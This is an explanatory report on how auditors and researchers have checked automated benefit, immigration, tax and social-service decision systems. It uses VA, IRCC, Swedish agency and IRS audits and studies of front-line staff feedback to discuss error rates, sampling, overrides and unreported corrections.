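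VBA also complained that the auditors hadn't explained how they knew hypertension claims were more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had made no such finding. They had sampled more of those claims to test an early suspicion, and VBA hadn't objected when they showed it their method at the start. It was reasonable, however, for VBA to ask how hypertension claims compared with the others, since this would help it improve the rules. The published estimates combine the two groups.

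### Burial benefits

Pension automation also handles burial claims, which can cover the funeral, the plot and transporting the veteran's body. The system can grant a claim or deny part of it. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being* (2025) reviewed 150 claims that the system completed between January 2023 and March 2024. It estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 claims (83%) contained an error and that about 2,000 led to underpayments, totaling $1.9 million.

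The 83% doesn't apply to all burial claims. The auditors chose from successful claimants whose files contained a funeral bill, who were more likely than others to have paid for transport. The system handled 90% of the burial allowances and 95% of the plot allowances correctly, and nearly all the trouble was with transport:

| What went wrong with transport costs | Estimated claims |
|---|---|
| The system refused them instead of sending the claim to staff | 4,000 |
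| VBA never paid them, despite supporting evidence | 1,300 |
| VBA made no decision on them, and the letter didn't mention them | 4,700 |

VBA had corrected the first group before the auditors looked at it. A law that took effect on 5 January 2023 had made more families eligible for transport costs, but the system had no rule for sending their claims to staff. The pension service had requested an update in August 2022, but it didn't fully understand the change in the law until VA's lawyers raised it in March 2023. The new rule took effect in August 2023. VBA then identified about 5,600 claims from the months between the law and the new rule that the system might have wrongly refused, and had staff review them.

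The problem of missing decisions lasted longer. Staff had also identified it in August 2022 and logged the need for a change, but the auditors still found it in claims from the following year, and families kept receiving incomplete letters while the change was pending. The pension service writes the requirements, while VA's technology office changes the code and also takes requests from other parts of VBA. An official in the pension service told the auditors that this could lead to competing priorities.

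Some claimants ticked "no" when the form asked about transport costs but enclosed a funeral bill that included them. MeriTalk describes one such claimant, a surviving spouse whose bill showed $735 for transport. The system paid for the burial and plot but didn't send the claim to staff or tell the spouse about the mistake. One section of VBA's manual said to refuse transport costs in these cases, while another said the bill could count as a claim, so a reviewer could have passed or failed the system's decision depending on which section they followed. VBA told staff in December 2024 that the bill could count.

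VA OIG's earlier *Audit of VBA's Automated Burial Payments* followed an October 2014 allegation that an automated system was authorizing improper burial payments. The auditors found that most payments went to living spouses as the regulations required, but that VBA's controls did not consistently prevent improper payments.

### What raters' overrides could have told developers

VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) concerns VBMS-R, the rating software. VBMS-R warns a rater who, for example, orders a new medical exam for a disability that is unlikely to change, or rates the same symptoms twice. The rater can override the warning but must give a reason. The review doesn't measure how often raters depart from the evidence tool's summaries, and when pension automation grants a claim end to end, no one is there to override it.

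The auditors estimated from a sample of 244 that raters made 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024. About 26,600 concerned repeat exams or double-counted symptoms. The auditors judged that 5,200 of these were unwarranted and another 4,700 were warranted but had an inadequate justification. VBA had no written guidance on what a justification should contain. The auditors linked 12 unwarranted overrides in the sample to about $67,200 in avoidable payments and exam costs.

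The auditors judged the other 24,100 overrides to be warranted, including changes to the ratings and start dates that the software had calculated. They based this on 46 cases, so by the rule of three, up to about 6% of these overrides could still be unwarranted. By the auditors' estimates, raters had good grounds for roughly nine in ten of all their overrides.

That adds up to about 45,600 warranted overrides in six months. In some, a rater was only dismissing a warning that didn't fit an unusual case. Others probably indicate faults in the software. VA OIG had reported in April 2025 that the calculator for start dates produced inaccurate dates, and all the sampled overrides of that calculator were warranted. An analyst who grouped the overrides by calculator and reason could have looked for such faults much earlier.

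VBA designed the override process partly to improve the software. It assigned its quality teams to review overrides in January 2018, but withdrew the procedures in February 2019 and the duty in July 2020. VBMS-R still had a tab for reviewing overrides and a dashboard that summarized them. The news site FedScoop quotes the auditors' finding that managers and quality teams weren't using either, and that some staff didn't know they existed. Raters therefore got no feedback on their overrides, and developers lost a regular source of information about the software.

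The inspector general has also tested VBMS-R with made-up cases instead of sampled claims. For VA OIG's *VBA’s Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025), auditors devised combinations of disabilities that a veteran could have and found that the calculator got some of them wrong. This method can expose errors in rare combinations, but it can't show how many veterans those errors have affected.

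### Which recommendations VBA has met

VA OIG has closed all four recommendations from the hypertension audit. It closed the one on consistent guidance in November 2024 and the one on quality assurance in September 2025. The recommendations to improve the summary sheets and to measure whether the tool saves time stayed open until December 2025, more than two years after the audit.

Two of the three recommendations on survivors' claims closed on 8 July 2026, after VBA revised the automation checklist and consulted lawyers about its modernization plan for Congress. The plan did not disclose that the system grants some claims without human involvement. The third recommendation, to make the decisions and letters comply with the law, was still open in late August. The auditors checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. VBA was moving to a new platform and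 planned to finish the corrections by the end of October 2026.

When VA OIG published its burial audit report, it closed the recommendation to make the manual consistent but kept the one on the software open until VBA had made the changes. VBA also accepted all five recommendations on overrides. It is testing a new dashboard and aims to finish it by the end of 2026.

The inspector general closes a recommendation when VBA provides enough evidence that it has acted. Closure is better evidence than a promise to act, but it doesn't show how often errors now occur. To find out whether the hypertension sheets are now reliable, someone would have to draw another random sample and apply the 2023 auditors' definition of a deficiency.

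### The 2026 dispute over accuracy

VBA has expanded the evidence tool to offices across the country and to more conditions. The tool was handling 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, according to an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, published by KSL. VA plans to use it on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027.

That April, Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, told a House committee that accuracy was improving. VBA put accuracy over the previous 12 months at close to 94%, the best in two years but below its 96% target. The Beam found a different trend in VA's data on higher-level reviews, in which a veteran asks VA to look at a decision again. Reviewers sent back about 23% of these cases in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool's launch, and 35% in fiscal year 2026. Over the same period, recorded errors in collecting evidence rose from more than 66,000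 a year to more than 329,000.

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) calculates its accuracy figure from a sample of approved and denied claims, and reviewers score each medical condition separately. If VBA decided each condition correctly 94% of the time, and errors were independent, only 73% of claims with five conditions would be entirely correct.

The figure also depends on reviewers noticing errors. In *Statement of Stephen Bracci*, Bracci (2024) told Congress on the inspector general's behalf that a 2020 audit found VBA's local quality reviewers had missed errors in about 35% of their reviews. When claims staff contested an error finding, managers wrongly overturned it about half the time. VBA has since satisfied the auditors' recommendations, and the national program is separate from the local one. But high scores from VA's internal reviewers still need checking, as with the Board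 of Veterans' Appeals, which reported over 90% accuracy for years.

Higher-level reviews, like appeals, include only decisions that a veteran chose to challenge. Reviewers may send a case back because they disagree with the decision or because VBA failed to collect evidence, such as a medical exam. The 35% is therefore not an error rate for all claims.

VBA's accuracy rate and the share of reviewed decisions sent back can diverge even when both are correct. Suppose VBA makes 10,000 decisions in each of two years and gets 600 wrong each year, for an accuracy of 94%. In the first year, 100 veterans ask for a review, and 23 of their decisions are wrong. In the second, 400 ask, perhaps because more of them have lawyers, and 140 of their decisions are wrong. The share sent back rises from 23% to 35%, while accuracy stays at 94%.

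VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, gave part of this explanation, saying that reviewers were finding more errors because the number of denials going to higher-level review had quadrupled since 2020. That could account for much of the rise in the number of errors, but more reviews don't by themselves raise the share sent back. For the share to rise, the mix of cases or the quality of decisions must have changed, or reviewers must have become stricter. Slaven didn't address the share when The Beam asked about it.

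He also said there was "no evidence" that the tool was causing errors. But in 2025, VBA staff in Chicago, Louisville and Puerto Rico told visitors from the American Legion, a veterans' organization, that the tool often missed details and failed to extract critical evidence. Staff have made similar complaints to Congress. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. VA had denied the veteran's asthma claim without an exam, and the Board sent the claim back.

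These accounts show that if the tool misses the records that make an exam necessary, it may wrongly pass the claim to a rater as ready to decide. The complaints match what auditors found on the hypertension sheets. But reports from three offices can't show how often such errors happen nationally. The visits also took place before the inspector general closed the recommendation on the sheets' accuracy in December 2025, so VBA may have fixed some of the problems since.

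Neither the 94% nor the 35% figure separates claims that went through the tool from those that didn't, and VA's published counts of evidence errors don't separate automated mistakes from human ones. During the same years, VBA also had to hire and train staff to handle additional claims under the PACT Act, which Congress passed in August 2022 to extend benefits to more veterans exposed to toxic substances. New raters could have made more errors with or without the tool.

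VBA could get much closer to an answer with records it probably has. It could mark whether the tool prepared the file for each returned case, then compare claims for the same condition from the same period. Because some offices got the tool before others, VBA could also compare changes in their error rates. The best test would be to choose at random which new claims go through the tool and have reviewers blindly re-decide a sample from both groups, using the veterans' full records.

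## What auditors found in other agencies

Auditors at the US veterans' agency re-examined claims and counted how many decisions were wrong. Auditors in Canada, in Sweden and at the US tax administration mostly looked at whether the agency was checking its own system. This kind of audit can show that a control is missing or that staff are skipping it, but it doesn't measure how often decisions are wrong.

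### A favourable finding in Canada

In April 2021, IRCC introduced an automated eligibility tool for people already in Canada whose spouse or partner sponsors them for permanent residence. Like most of IRCC's tools, it approves eligibility in routine cases and leaves everything else to officers.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined eight programs, including this one, over 2022. It found that IRCC had assessed the tool's results as the Treasury Board's directive requires. The department had also arranged a peer review, analysed the tool's possible effects on different groups, and set up a quality assurance plan to verify that the tool reached the same decision as an officer would. In December 2023, Carol McCalla of the Auditor General's office told a parliamentary committee that IRCC had complied with the requirements,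 "particularly in its quality management" of the tool (openparliament.ca, 2023).

This independently supports IRCC's account of its controls, but only the claim that it has a plan. A department can comply with the directive without showing that its tool is accurate. The auditors didn't publish a rate of agreement between the tool and officers. They read 408 backlogged files from the eight programs, but only to find the causes of delay.

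### A delay that a sample of approvals would miss

The auditors' criticism was about waiting times:

| | Tool passed eligibility | Officer assessed eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
| Applications finished | 67% | 51% |
| Applications still waiting | 33% | 49% |

The real gap is probably wider than 1.8 months. The averages presumably leave out unfinished applications, which have no final processing time yet, and the manual group had more of them.

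IRCC had intended to spend some of the time saved by the tool on files that needed an officer, so that they would take about as long as the automatically approved ones. It didn't monitor whether this happened. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also found that IRCC had not moved the staff and money needed to keep waiting times similar. The department knew it was finishing the automatically approved files sooner to meet its admission targets, but it had no plan to reduce the difference.

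Applicants of some nationalities waited much longer than others. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea received automatic approvals more often and waited less than average. The auditors accepted that conditions in an applicant's country might make a file more complex, but IRCC had not examined how much of the delay this explained.

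A sample of automatic approvals would have revealed none of this. It would have contained hardly any Haitian applicants, because the tool passed hardly any, and officers would have compared findings on eligibility, not waiting times. If officers fully assessed 50 applications that the tool was ready to pass and reached the same result on all 50, that would be good evidence that the tool's approvals were correct. Applicants it did not approve could still have waited twice as long.

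IRCC could still use such a sample to explain the delay, if it recorded how long the sampled files took. Files picked at random from the tool's approvals are as simple, on average, as the other approvals. If the sampled files went through ordinary manual processing and took nine months, while the others took 7.7, complexity could not be the reason. If they also took 7.7 months, complexity would be a much better explanation for the slower group. The comparison fails if a special team reviews the sampled files quickly, because they would then skip the queue that IRCC wanted to measure.

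The auditors found a different fault without judging any application on its merits. IRCC uses electronic codes to direct files through processing, and some of these codes belonged to people who had left the department. Of nearly 6,000 applications, 57 were assigned to former employees, and each was delayed by between 4 and 22 months. IRCC reassigned them all before the audit ended. Once a department knows to look for this fault, it can search its whole database instead of a sample.

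### IRCC's reply

IRCC agreed with the recommendation to examine the differences in processing times and reduce them where possible. In *PACP* (2023), IRCC's briefing note for the committee hearing, officials promised to report on both groups' waiting times by 1 January 2024. IRCC would then judge whether the differences merited further action. If more resources could reduce them, it would prepare a plan by 1 April 2024.

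In the note, IRCC also argued that the tool doesn't directly lengthen anyone's wait, because it neither puts applications on hold nor moves routine ones up the queue. That may be true, but people choose which files to finish. In 2022, IRCC finalized more than 21,000 family applications within six months of receiving them, while at least 25,000 older ones were still waiting at the end of the year. In its own analysis, IRCC identified pressure to meet the admission targets as a key reason for taking newer files first. An application that arrives with eligibility already settled takes less work, so an office trying to meet a target has a reason to choose it.

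IRCC said it had been monitoring the tool, which seems to contradict the auditors. Both statements could be correct if IRCC monitored the tool's decisions but not its effect on waiting times.

According to IRCC, the tool may leave a file to an officer because information is missing, the family includes dependent children, or the file contains birth or marriage certificates from a region officers seldom deal with. The last reason might account for some of the Haitian cases. If so, nearly everyone from one country could end up in the slower group even if no rule mentioned that country. By the end of October 2023, officers had finalized more than 63,500 applications that the tool had sorted. With that many, IRCC could compare applicants from different countries who had similar families and paperwork.

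### Three Swedish agencies

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) is based partly on a survey of 13 agencies, which together made 121 million fully automated decisions in 2019. At that volume, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 121,000 wrong decisions a year. None of the agencies used AI to make decisions.

The auditors examined decisions on parental benefit at the Social Insurance Agency, yearly income tax for individuals at the Tax Agency, and learner's permits at the Transport Agency. After automation, people got their decisions faster and administrative costs did not rise. Treatment also became more equal, since every case went through the same automatic checks. But the agencies rarely checked afterwards whether fully automated decisions had been correct, and the auditors concluded that the agencies were poorly equipped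 to find and fix wrong decisions.

The full report in Swedish, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), describes what each agency did about cases with a high risk of fraud or error:

| Agency | Decision | Manual checks of random or high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Social Insurance Agency | Parental benefit | Planned since 2014, but not permanent by 2020 |
| Tax Agency | Income tax | Risk-based checks, but too few, and officers skipped some |
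| Transport Agency | Learner's permits | None, and no plans to introduce any |

The Social Insurance Agency had started pilots, identified a clear area of risk, and recognized that manual checks would reduce the share of wrong payments. One of the risks it rated highest in 2019 was paying benefit for a child whose right to live in Sweden had ended without the parent reporting it. A reviewer who looked up the child's current status would find this error, but developers testing the software wouldn't, because the software would be applying the right rule to old information.

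The Transport Agency gave several reasons for having no manual checks, including legal limits on the kinds of targeted checks it can make. Those limits are a weaker reason for having no random checks, which don't single anyone out. The agency's licensing department also depended on automation because it had too few officers to handle all the cases by hand.

The Transport Agency's system fully automated 56% of decisions on learner's permits in 2019, and the auditors recommended that the agency consider raising that share. They also told all three agencies to check afterwards that their automated decisions were correct. If the Transport Agency acted only on the first recommendation, it would issue more decisions that nobody checks.

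### Why software tests and case counts were not enough

All three agencies relied mainly on testing their software. The Social Insurance Agency and the Transport Agency also tracked how many cases came in, how many went out and how long the queues were. The Social Insurance Agency also compared the share of cases that ended in each outcome with the share it expected.

Watching volumes works well for noticing a sudden breakdown but poorly for noticing a mistake that has been there from the start. When the Transport Agency's system slowed down in 2019, the IT department and customer service officers both noticed because the queues had grown abnormally long. Similarly, if an update cuts the share of applications a program grants from 90% to 70%, staff will probably ask why within days. But if the program has wrongly refused a steady 1% of applicants since its first day, those refusals are part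 of the rate staff consider normal. Errors can also cancel out, so that 200 wrongful grants and 200 wrongful refusals leave the totals unchanged.

According to Riksrevisionen, the Social Insurance Agency's IT department tested whether the system's decisions met its requirements. Such tests can't reveal errors in the requirements themselves, and neither can the US veterans' agency's checklist for automated survivors' claims. The Swedish agencies knew about this risk and told the auditors that translating legislation into code correctly was critical to getting decisions right.

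Many of the 13 Swedish agencies surveyed said they carried out random checks of finished decisions, so the three agencies could have asked those agencies how to do it.

### Checks that officers skipped

The Tax Agency's system flags some returns as risky and assigns them to officers to check. The auditors found that the agency made too few of these checks, given how many deductions people claimed and how often the deductions were wrong. Officers also chose to skip some of the assigned checks, and the agency didn't follow up the results of the checks they made.

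Skipped checks leave errors uncorrected and can also distort the agency's estimate of how common errors are. Suppose the system assigns officers 1,000 returns to check, and 300 contain errors. Officers skip 400 returns, mostly long ones with complicated deductions, and 200 of those 400 contain errors. They find errors in 100 of the 600 returns they check, or about 17%, although the true rate for all the assigned returns is 30%. If they had instead skipped returns that looked fine at a glance, the estimate would have been too high. An agency can estimate the distortion by recording every skipped check and having someone complete a random sample of them.

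The auditors also found that nobody at the Tax Agency had clear responsibility for the automated process as a whole. The agency's rules did not delegate automated decisions to anyone, so the agency concluded that formal responsibility lay with the director general. Employees knew their own parts of the process, but an officer who found a fault affecting several parts would have had no obvious person to report it to.

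The government responded to the audit on 25 February 2021, according to the Swedish parliament (Riksdagen, 2021). Before that, a member of parliament had asked the social insurance minister how the government would make sure the Social Insurance Agency carried out the audit's recommendations. The ministry (Socialdepartementet) published the minister's answer as *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och beivrande av fusk* (roughly, "automated decision-making and action against cheating").

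The auditors' advice on parental benefit had a similar emphasis. They wanted more checks based on risk profiles to prevent wrong payments. These checks mostly select parents who may have been overpaid. To find parents whom the system wrongly refused, the agency would have to include some randomly chosen refusals in its follow-up.

### What random audits add in taxation

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses AI models to choose which returns to audit. Each audit also tests the model, because the auditor finds out whether the chosen return was wrong. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent watchdog, examined such models in two IRS divisions, one for large businesses and one for small businesses and the self-employed. The IRS had trained them on current tax returns instead of the results of past audits. According to Accounting Today,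 TIGTA said the agency should still use audit results, where it has them, to monitor and improve the models.

However, those results cover only the returns that the model picked. In an invented example, restaurants and builders each file 10,000 returns, and 10% of the returns in each group contain errors. The model flags 600 restaurants and 200 builders, and auditors find errors in half of the flagged returns in each group, or 300 from restaurants and 100 from builders. Anyone who saw only these figures might conclude that restaurants make three times as many mistakes as builders.

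If the agency also audited 400 randomly chosen returns from each group, it would find about 40 errors in each. Unlike the audits the model selected, this sample would show that the groups are equally accurate and that the model selects one of them three times as often. It would also let the agency estimate how many faulty returns the model misses, which is 700 of the 1,000 from restaurants and 900 of the 1,000 from builders.

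Random audits also give developers better training data. If a developer retrained the model only on flagged returns, the data would contain many more examples of restaurants' errors than of builders', and the model might then flag even more restaurants. But random audits cost more for each error they find. In the example, about 720 of the 800 randomly chosen businesses would have to produce their records for an auditor who found nothing wrong.

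IRS officials told GAO that a smaller enforcement staff would carry out fewer audits and collect less data for training models, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026). One official said the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because there might be nobody left to do the audits. The IRS research unit, one of the agency's most active users of AI, had lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time.

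GAO also found that the IRS's list of its AI uses was incomplete, even though it had grown from 10 active uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. An agency is unlikely to sample the output of a system that isn't on its list.

### Missing test records at the IRS

In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on five AI uses that help the IRS choose its cases. All five were "high-impact", a category for which the White House budget office requires extra safeguards. Four had no records of data quality testing, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The fifth had documents describing many of the procedures staff used.

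IRS program managers and data scientists said their teams had checked the data for all five models and found it suitable. Because records are missing, nobody outside those teams can confirm this. The teams may well be right, and the missing records don't show that a model is selecting the wrong taxpayers. An agency also needs its original test results to notice drift in a model's performance. If a model's flags were right 60% of the time last month, that could be a sharp fall or a slight improvement, depending on how it performed at the start.

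The IRS had a particular reason to keep records because of the data it used. All five uses draw on a large internal database called the Compliance Data Warehouse. Staff are told on its web page not to rely on the database in place of the source systems for operational decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Choosing whom to audit looks like an operational decision. If the warehouse holds an old copy of a return that the taxpayer has since corrected, a model could flag an error that no longer exists.

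Two of the five uses also had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that followed older guidance. The budget office had given agencies until April 2026 to adopt its minimum safeguards, which include such assessments, and had told them to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply. Managers in the IRS research unit said that by July the Treasury had still not told them how to apply the rules.

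TIGTA looked at only five uses, while the IRS listed 225 in December 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about the rest. The managers also admitted that they hadn't made standard data checks a priority before using data in high-impact models, which suggests that lost paperwork doesn't fully explain the gaps.

The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. It said that on 13 July it had introduced standard procedures for evaluating data, and it promised to finish the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. The teams behind the four undocumented models would still have to test them again to get a baseline for later results, because nobody recorded the results of the original tests.

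## What front-line staff say happens to their reports

An agency can have a form for reporting faults and still ignore what staff write on it. To find out what happens to reports, researchers have interviewed staff and sat in on their meetings, and public inquiries have taken sworn evidence. These accounts can explain how a reporting channel works or why it fails, but not how often it fails or whether it lowers a system's error rate, because they come from a few people who weren't chosen at random, and researchers rarely check the cases described.

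### What reaches the developers

Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people in late 2016. Most were public servants or contractors who built predictive models or managed the projects. The interviewees worked in five countries outside the United States, in fields such as tax, policing, justice and child protection. The interviews therefore mostly show what developers learned from front-line staff, rather than what the staff tried to tell them.

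A modeller in a regional police department built a model to predict when the force would need the most staff for missing-person reports. One woman called whenever her child was out after 10 p.m., and usually called back about half an hour later to say everything was fine. Because of her calls, children seemed in the data to go missing at ten every night. An officer who regularly took the calls could easily have explained the pattern. The modeller eventually removed her from the model by hand.

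The same modeller tried to predict human trafficking. The police had very few reports of it until someone in intelligence received a tip and looked into car washes. The model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. As a hypothetical example, suppose the police knew of five cases in five kinds of business and then found 20 more at car washes. Four-fifths of the model's examples would come from car washes, even if trafficking was just as common elsewhere.

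The police changed where they looked, which changed the data, but nobody made a mistake that an officer could have reported. Veale and colleagues point out that the people who collect data may not know that a model uses it, and the modellers may not hear that collection has changed. So developers need to hear about changes in how officers work as well as complaints about results.

In one national predictive policing project, intelligence officers looked at the areas where the software predicted a lot of crime and added local knowledge, for instance that new locks had made a building harder to burgle. Each week, they presented their view to patrol officers and managers. This improves the week's patrols, but the model improves only if someone also records the new locks. Otherwise, the old burglaries will keep raising the building's predicted risk.

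People can also complain about a system that is working correctly. At one tax agency, a new model flagged deductions that the law didn't allow but that the agency had often accepted by mistake in earlier years. Many people called to complain. The agency left the law and the model as they were, but built a tool that gave call centre staff an explanation to offer each caller.

The analytics lead at that agency didn't tell tax auditors which risk indicators a model used, fearing that the auditors would base their investigations on the indicators instead of the model's results. This makes it harder for staff to report a specific fault, just as leaving rules out of the user manual did at IRCC.

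Developers may also have little reason to look for errors. Many interviewees thought the most important measure of a model was whether a client bought it or their own department used it. By that measure, a model that officers use without complaint is a success, even if they have stopped reporting its faults because nobody answers.

A reporting channel can also depend too heavily on one person. One manager called their modeller "the single point of failure for the entire force", and several other modellers had recently changed jobs or were about to. When a modeller leaves, officers lose the contact they knew to call, so an agency should assign reports to a post that someone always fills.

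### A feedback process that closed

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) questioned front-line staff in a US county that had used an algorithm for more than two years to decide who comes first on its housing waiting lists. The algorithm uses government records to predict whether a homeless person will, over the next 12 months, visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a mental hospital at public expense, or go to jail. It turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores get priority.

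The researchers spoke to 21 people: four county workers who ran the algorithm, five staff at nonprofits that serve homeless people, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The county workers had worked in their unit for between 18 months and three years. Four workers from one unit are too few to show how common an opinion is among county staff, but they could describe how the county treated their objections.

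Before the algorithm, the county used a questionnaire, and one service provider recalled that staff and outside organisations could discuss adding questions to it at least once a year. The county held a few sessions to introduce the algorithm before launch, but workers and service providers knew of no follow-up. It still held regular feedback sessions about its housing programs, but these typically avoided anything that seemed too technical.

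County workers said many of their colleagues doubted that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about the algorithm. One of the four workers shared this doubt about members of the public, and thought they could comment on their experience of the housing program but not on the assessment.

Kuo and colleagues tested this assumption using short comic strips they drew about eight stages of the algorithm's development, such as choosing the data and defining what to predict. Each strip left a panel blank for the participant's own ideas, and the researchers then revealed what the county had done. With this help, participants criticised particular design choices in detail. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average.

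A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week for two years, then moves into a tent and stops going. The person's health is probably worse, but the records contain fewer visits. Others pointed out that free clinics and street medical teams keep no records the algorithm can use, so their patients may look healthier than they are. A worker also noticed that past cases no longer resembled new ones, because the county had once mainly housed people who phoned for help and a new program sent staff out to find people who didn't.

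Nobody checked these claims against case files, and some may be wrong, but a developer can still act on them. For example, the county could list everyone whose hospital visits had suddenly stopped, have outreach workers find a random sample of them, and compare their condition with their scores. Without the worker's remark, the county would have no reason to pick out that group.

Staff also had trouble correcting individual scores. If a worker thinks a score is too low, the county's procedure allows a second assessment based on a questionnaire and, in rare cases, a special request for priority. But one worker said they were "really not supposed to" run the second assessment. The same worker described a client with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. The worker had to push hard for a special request because the ordinary process would not help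 him.

That worker also said a supervisor had passed on a message from the developers not to ask "what's in the sausage". This account is third-hand, but it fits what the workers said about themselves. They weren't told how the algorithm weighed its inputs, so they made up theories about when it was unreliable.

After the sessions, some service providers contacted the county to try to improve the system. They had already known about the algorithm, but one reported having understood it only in general terms. These providers, at least, seem to have been hindered by a lack of information and by not being asked, rather than by a lack of ability.

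### When staff change the data instead

Staff who can't get a system changed may alter the data they enter into it. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe this at a private, nonprofit agency in the American Midwest that provides child welfare services under a state contract. Over two years, Saxena watched 80 meetings where staff planned children's care, then interviewed 20 people, including eight supervisors, six specialists in finding children permanent homes, two data specialists and only two case managers. The researchers chose experienced staff because most case managers leave within two years, so the newest workers' views are largely missing.

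The state requires the agency to use an assessment called CANS, which has 104 items about a child's needs and strengths. Staff repeat it every six months. Its designers meant it to help people discuss a child's care, but an algorithm now uses the answers to recommend mental health services, set the level of foster care, and calculate how much the state pays the foster parents.

Foster parents are paid less when a child gets better. One supervisor complained that those who take a child to therapy and help them settle down earn less than those who do nothing. Good foster homes are scarce, and moving a child repeatedly does harm, so case managers raise the scores to maintain the payments and avoid another move. Some foster parents also press for higher scores just to earn more. New case managers learn from experienced ones how far they can raise a score without attracting attention.

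Staff also change scores for reasons unrelated to money. One child became seriously ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to look after them. The assessment covers only the past 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance. When a child needed a residential centre but none had room, staff lowered or altered the scores to fit an available placement.

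Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", because staff do it to make a badly designed system serve the child. But each repair hides the fault from whoever maintains the algorithm. In an invented example, 30 of 100 foster children have high needs, and staff score another 20 as high-need to protect their placements. If 15 of the 30 and 18 of the 20 stay in the same home for a year, the data will record a stable home for 33 of 50 high-need children (66%). The true figure is 15 of 30, or 50%. A developer would conclude that high-need children are doing better than they are, and might recommend less support for them.

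A sample review would probably miss this unless reviewers reassessed some of the children without knowing the first scores or the payment that depended on them.

Staff were unlikely to report the problem. A case manager who explained why the scores were wrong would have to admit to changing them, and the foster family might lose money. According to Saxena and Guha, the case managers also had no training in how data and statistical uncertainty work. The staff didn't all see the same problems, either. A therapist knew that children often behave worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to deal with their trauma, so a worse score could be a good sign. Other staff weren't aware of this concern, so a developer who consulted only case managers would not have heard it.

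The agency had also developed its own tool, 7ei, which most of the staff preferred. At meetings, staff discuss a family under seven headings, such as the child's relationships and the support available to carers, and score each one. The tool shows how the scores change over time but doesn't make predictions. A decline in a child's ability to regulate their emotions, for example, leads to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. Staff notes stay linked to the scores, so managers can see why a score changed.

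Staff said that 7ei improved their discussions and some families' outcomes, though the study didn't measure outcomes independently. The agency also spent a lot on training and on time for meetings, which could have helped even without the tool. Nobody's pay depends on a 7ei score, so staff have less reason to falsify it than a CANS score. The notes also give managers an explanation that a CANS score alone lacks.

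An earlier study of the same child welfare system, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), drew on eight months of fieldwork, 55 meetings and 20 interviews. It compared four algorithms, including these two, and concluded that such tools need the trust of both caseworkers and managers. The two studies share a setting and two researchers, so they don't independently confirm each other.

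Saxena and Guha summarise research by Kawakami and colleagues on the hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who sometimes saw miscalculated risk scores. These workers received very little information about how their tool worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways. They turned figuring it out into a kind of group game. The staff in the housing study had also made up their own theories. Such theories might contain good evidence of a fault, but they help developers only if someone writes them down and passes them on.

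### What silence does to the numbers

Developers who can't speak to officers often rely on counts of overrides and reports. These counts depend on how easy and safe it is to record a disagreement. Suppose a faulty rule affects 1,000 claims a year. Officers open 100 of them and recognise the fault in 40. They correct all 40 but record only 20 as overrides, because the form takes ten minutes. Four officers write to the developer.

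The developer has four reports of a fault that affected 1,000 people. If managers then tell staff to override less often, officers may correct fewer claims, or correct them without leaving a record. Recorded overrides might fall from 20 to five, and the drop would look like an improvement in the system. The housing county would have the same problem if it took a low number of second assessments as evidence that its scores were accurate.

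Unrecorded corrections also affect a machine-learning model when developers retrain it. If an officer grants a claim by changing the income figure instead of overriding the result, the new data will show that the system correctly approved a claimant with low income. The model will learn nothing about the late wages or missing records that caused the problem. If officers record the original figure, the correction and the reason, developers can retrieve all three.

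Staff may override good advice, so it is a mistake to treat every override as an error by the system. One police leader told Veale and colleagues that helicopter pilots disliked being told where to fly, while motorcycle officers were happy to follow similar directions. The pilots would probably have overridden the advice more often than the motorcycle officers even if it was equally good for both groups. A manager in a justice ministry also worried that staff would follow a model only when it agreed with their intuition. A developer should read the reasons for a sample of overrides before changing the system.

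### Software built by people who knew the work

Letting staff build the software is one way to shorten the route from staff to developer. Insight, the program that checks draft disability decisions at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), began in the office that handles appeals. Much of what is known about its origins comes from *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022). One of its four authors, Gerald Ray, is a former deputy head of that office, so the account is well informed but not independent.

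After its request for extra staff was turned down, the appeals office decided not to publicise its projects or ask for money, an approach Glaze and colleagues call "stealth innovation". To free up time, it set productivity standards and cut the time new staff needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Cases completed per employee rose from 94 in the 2009 fiscal year to 161 in 2017. The office borrowed a data scientist from another part of the agency and recruited lawyers with a background in data science.

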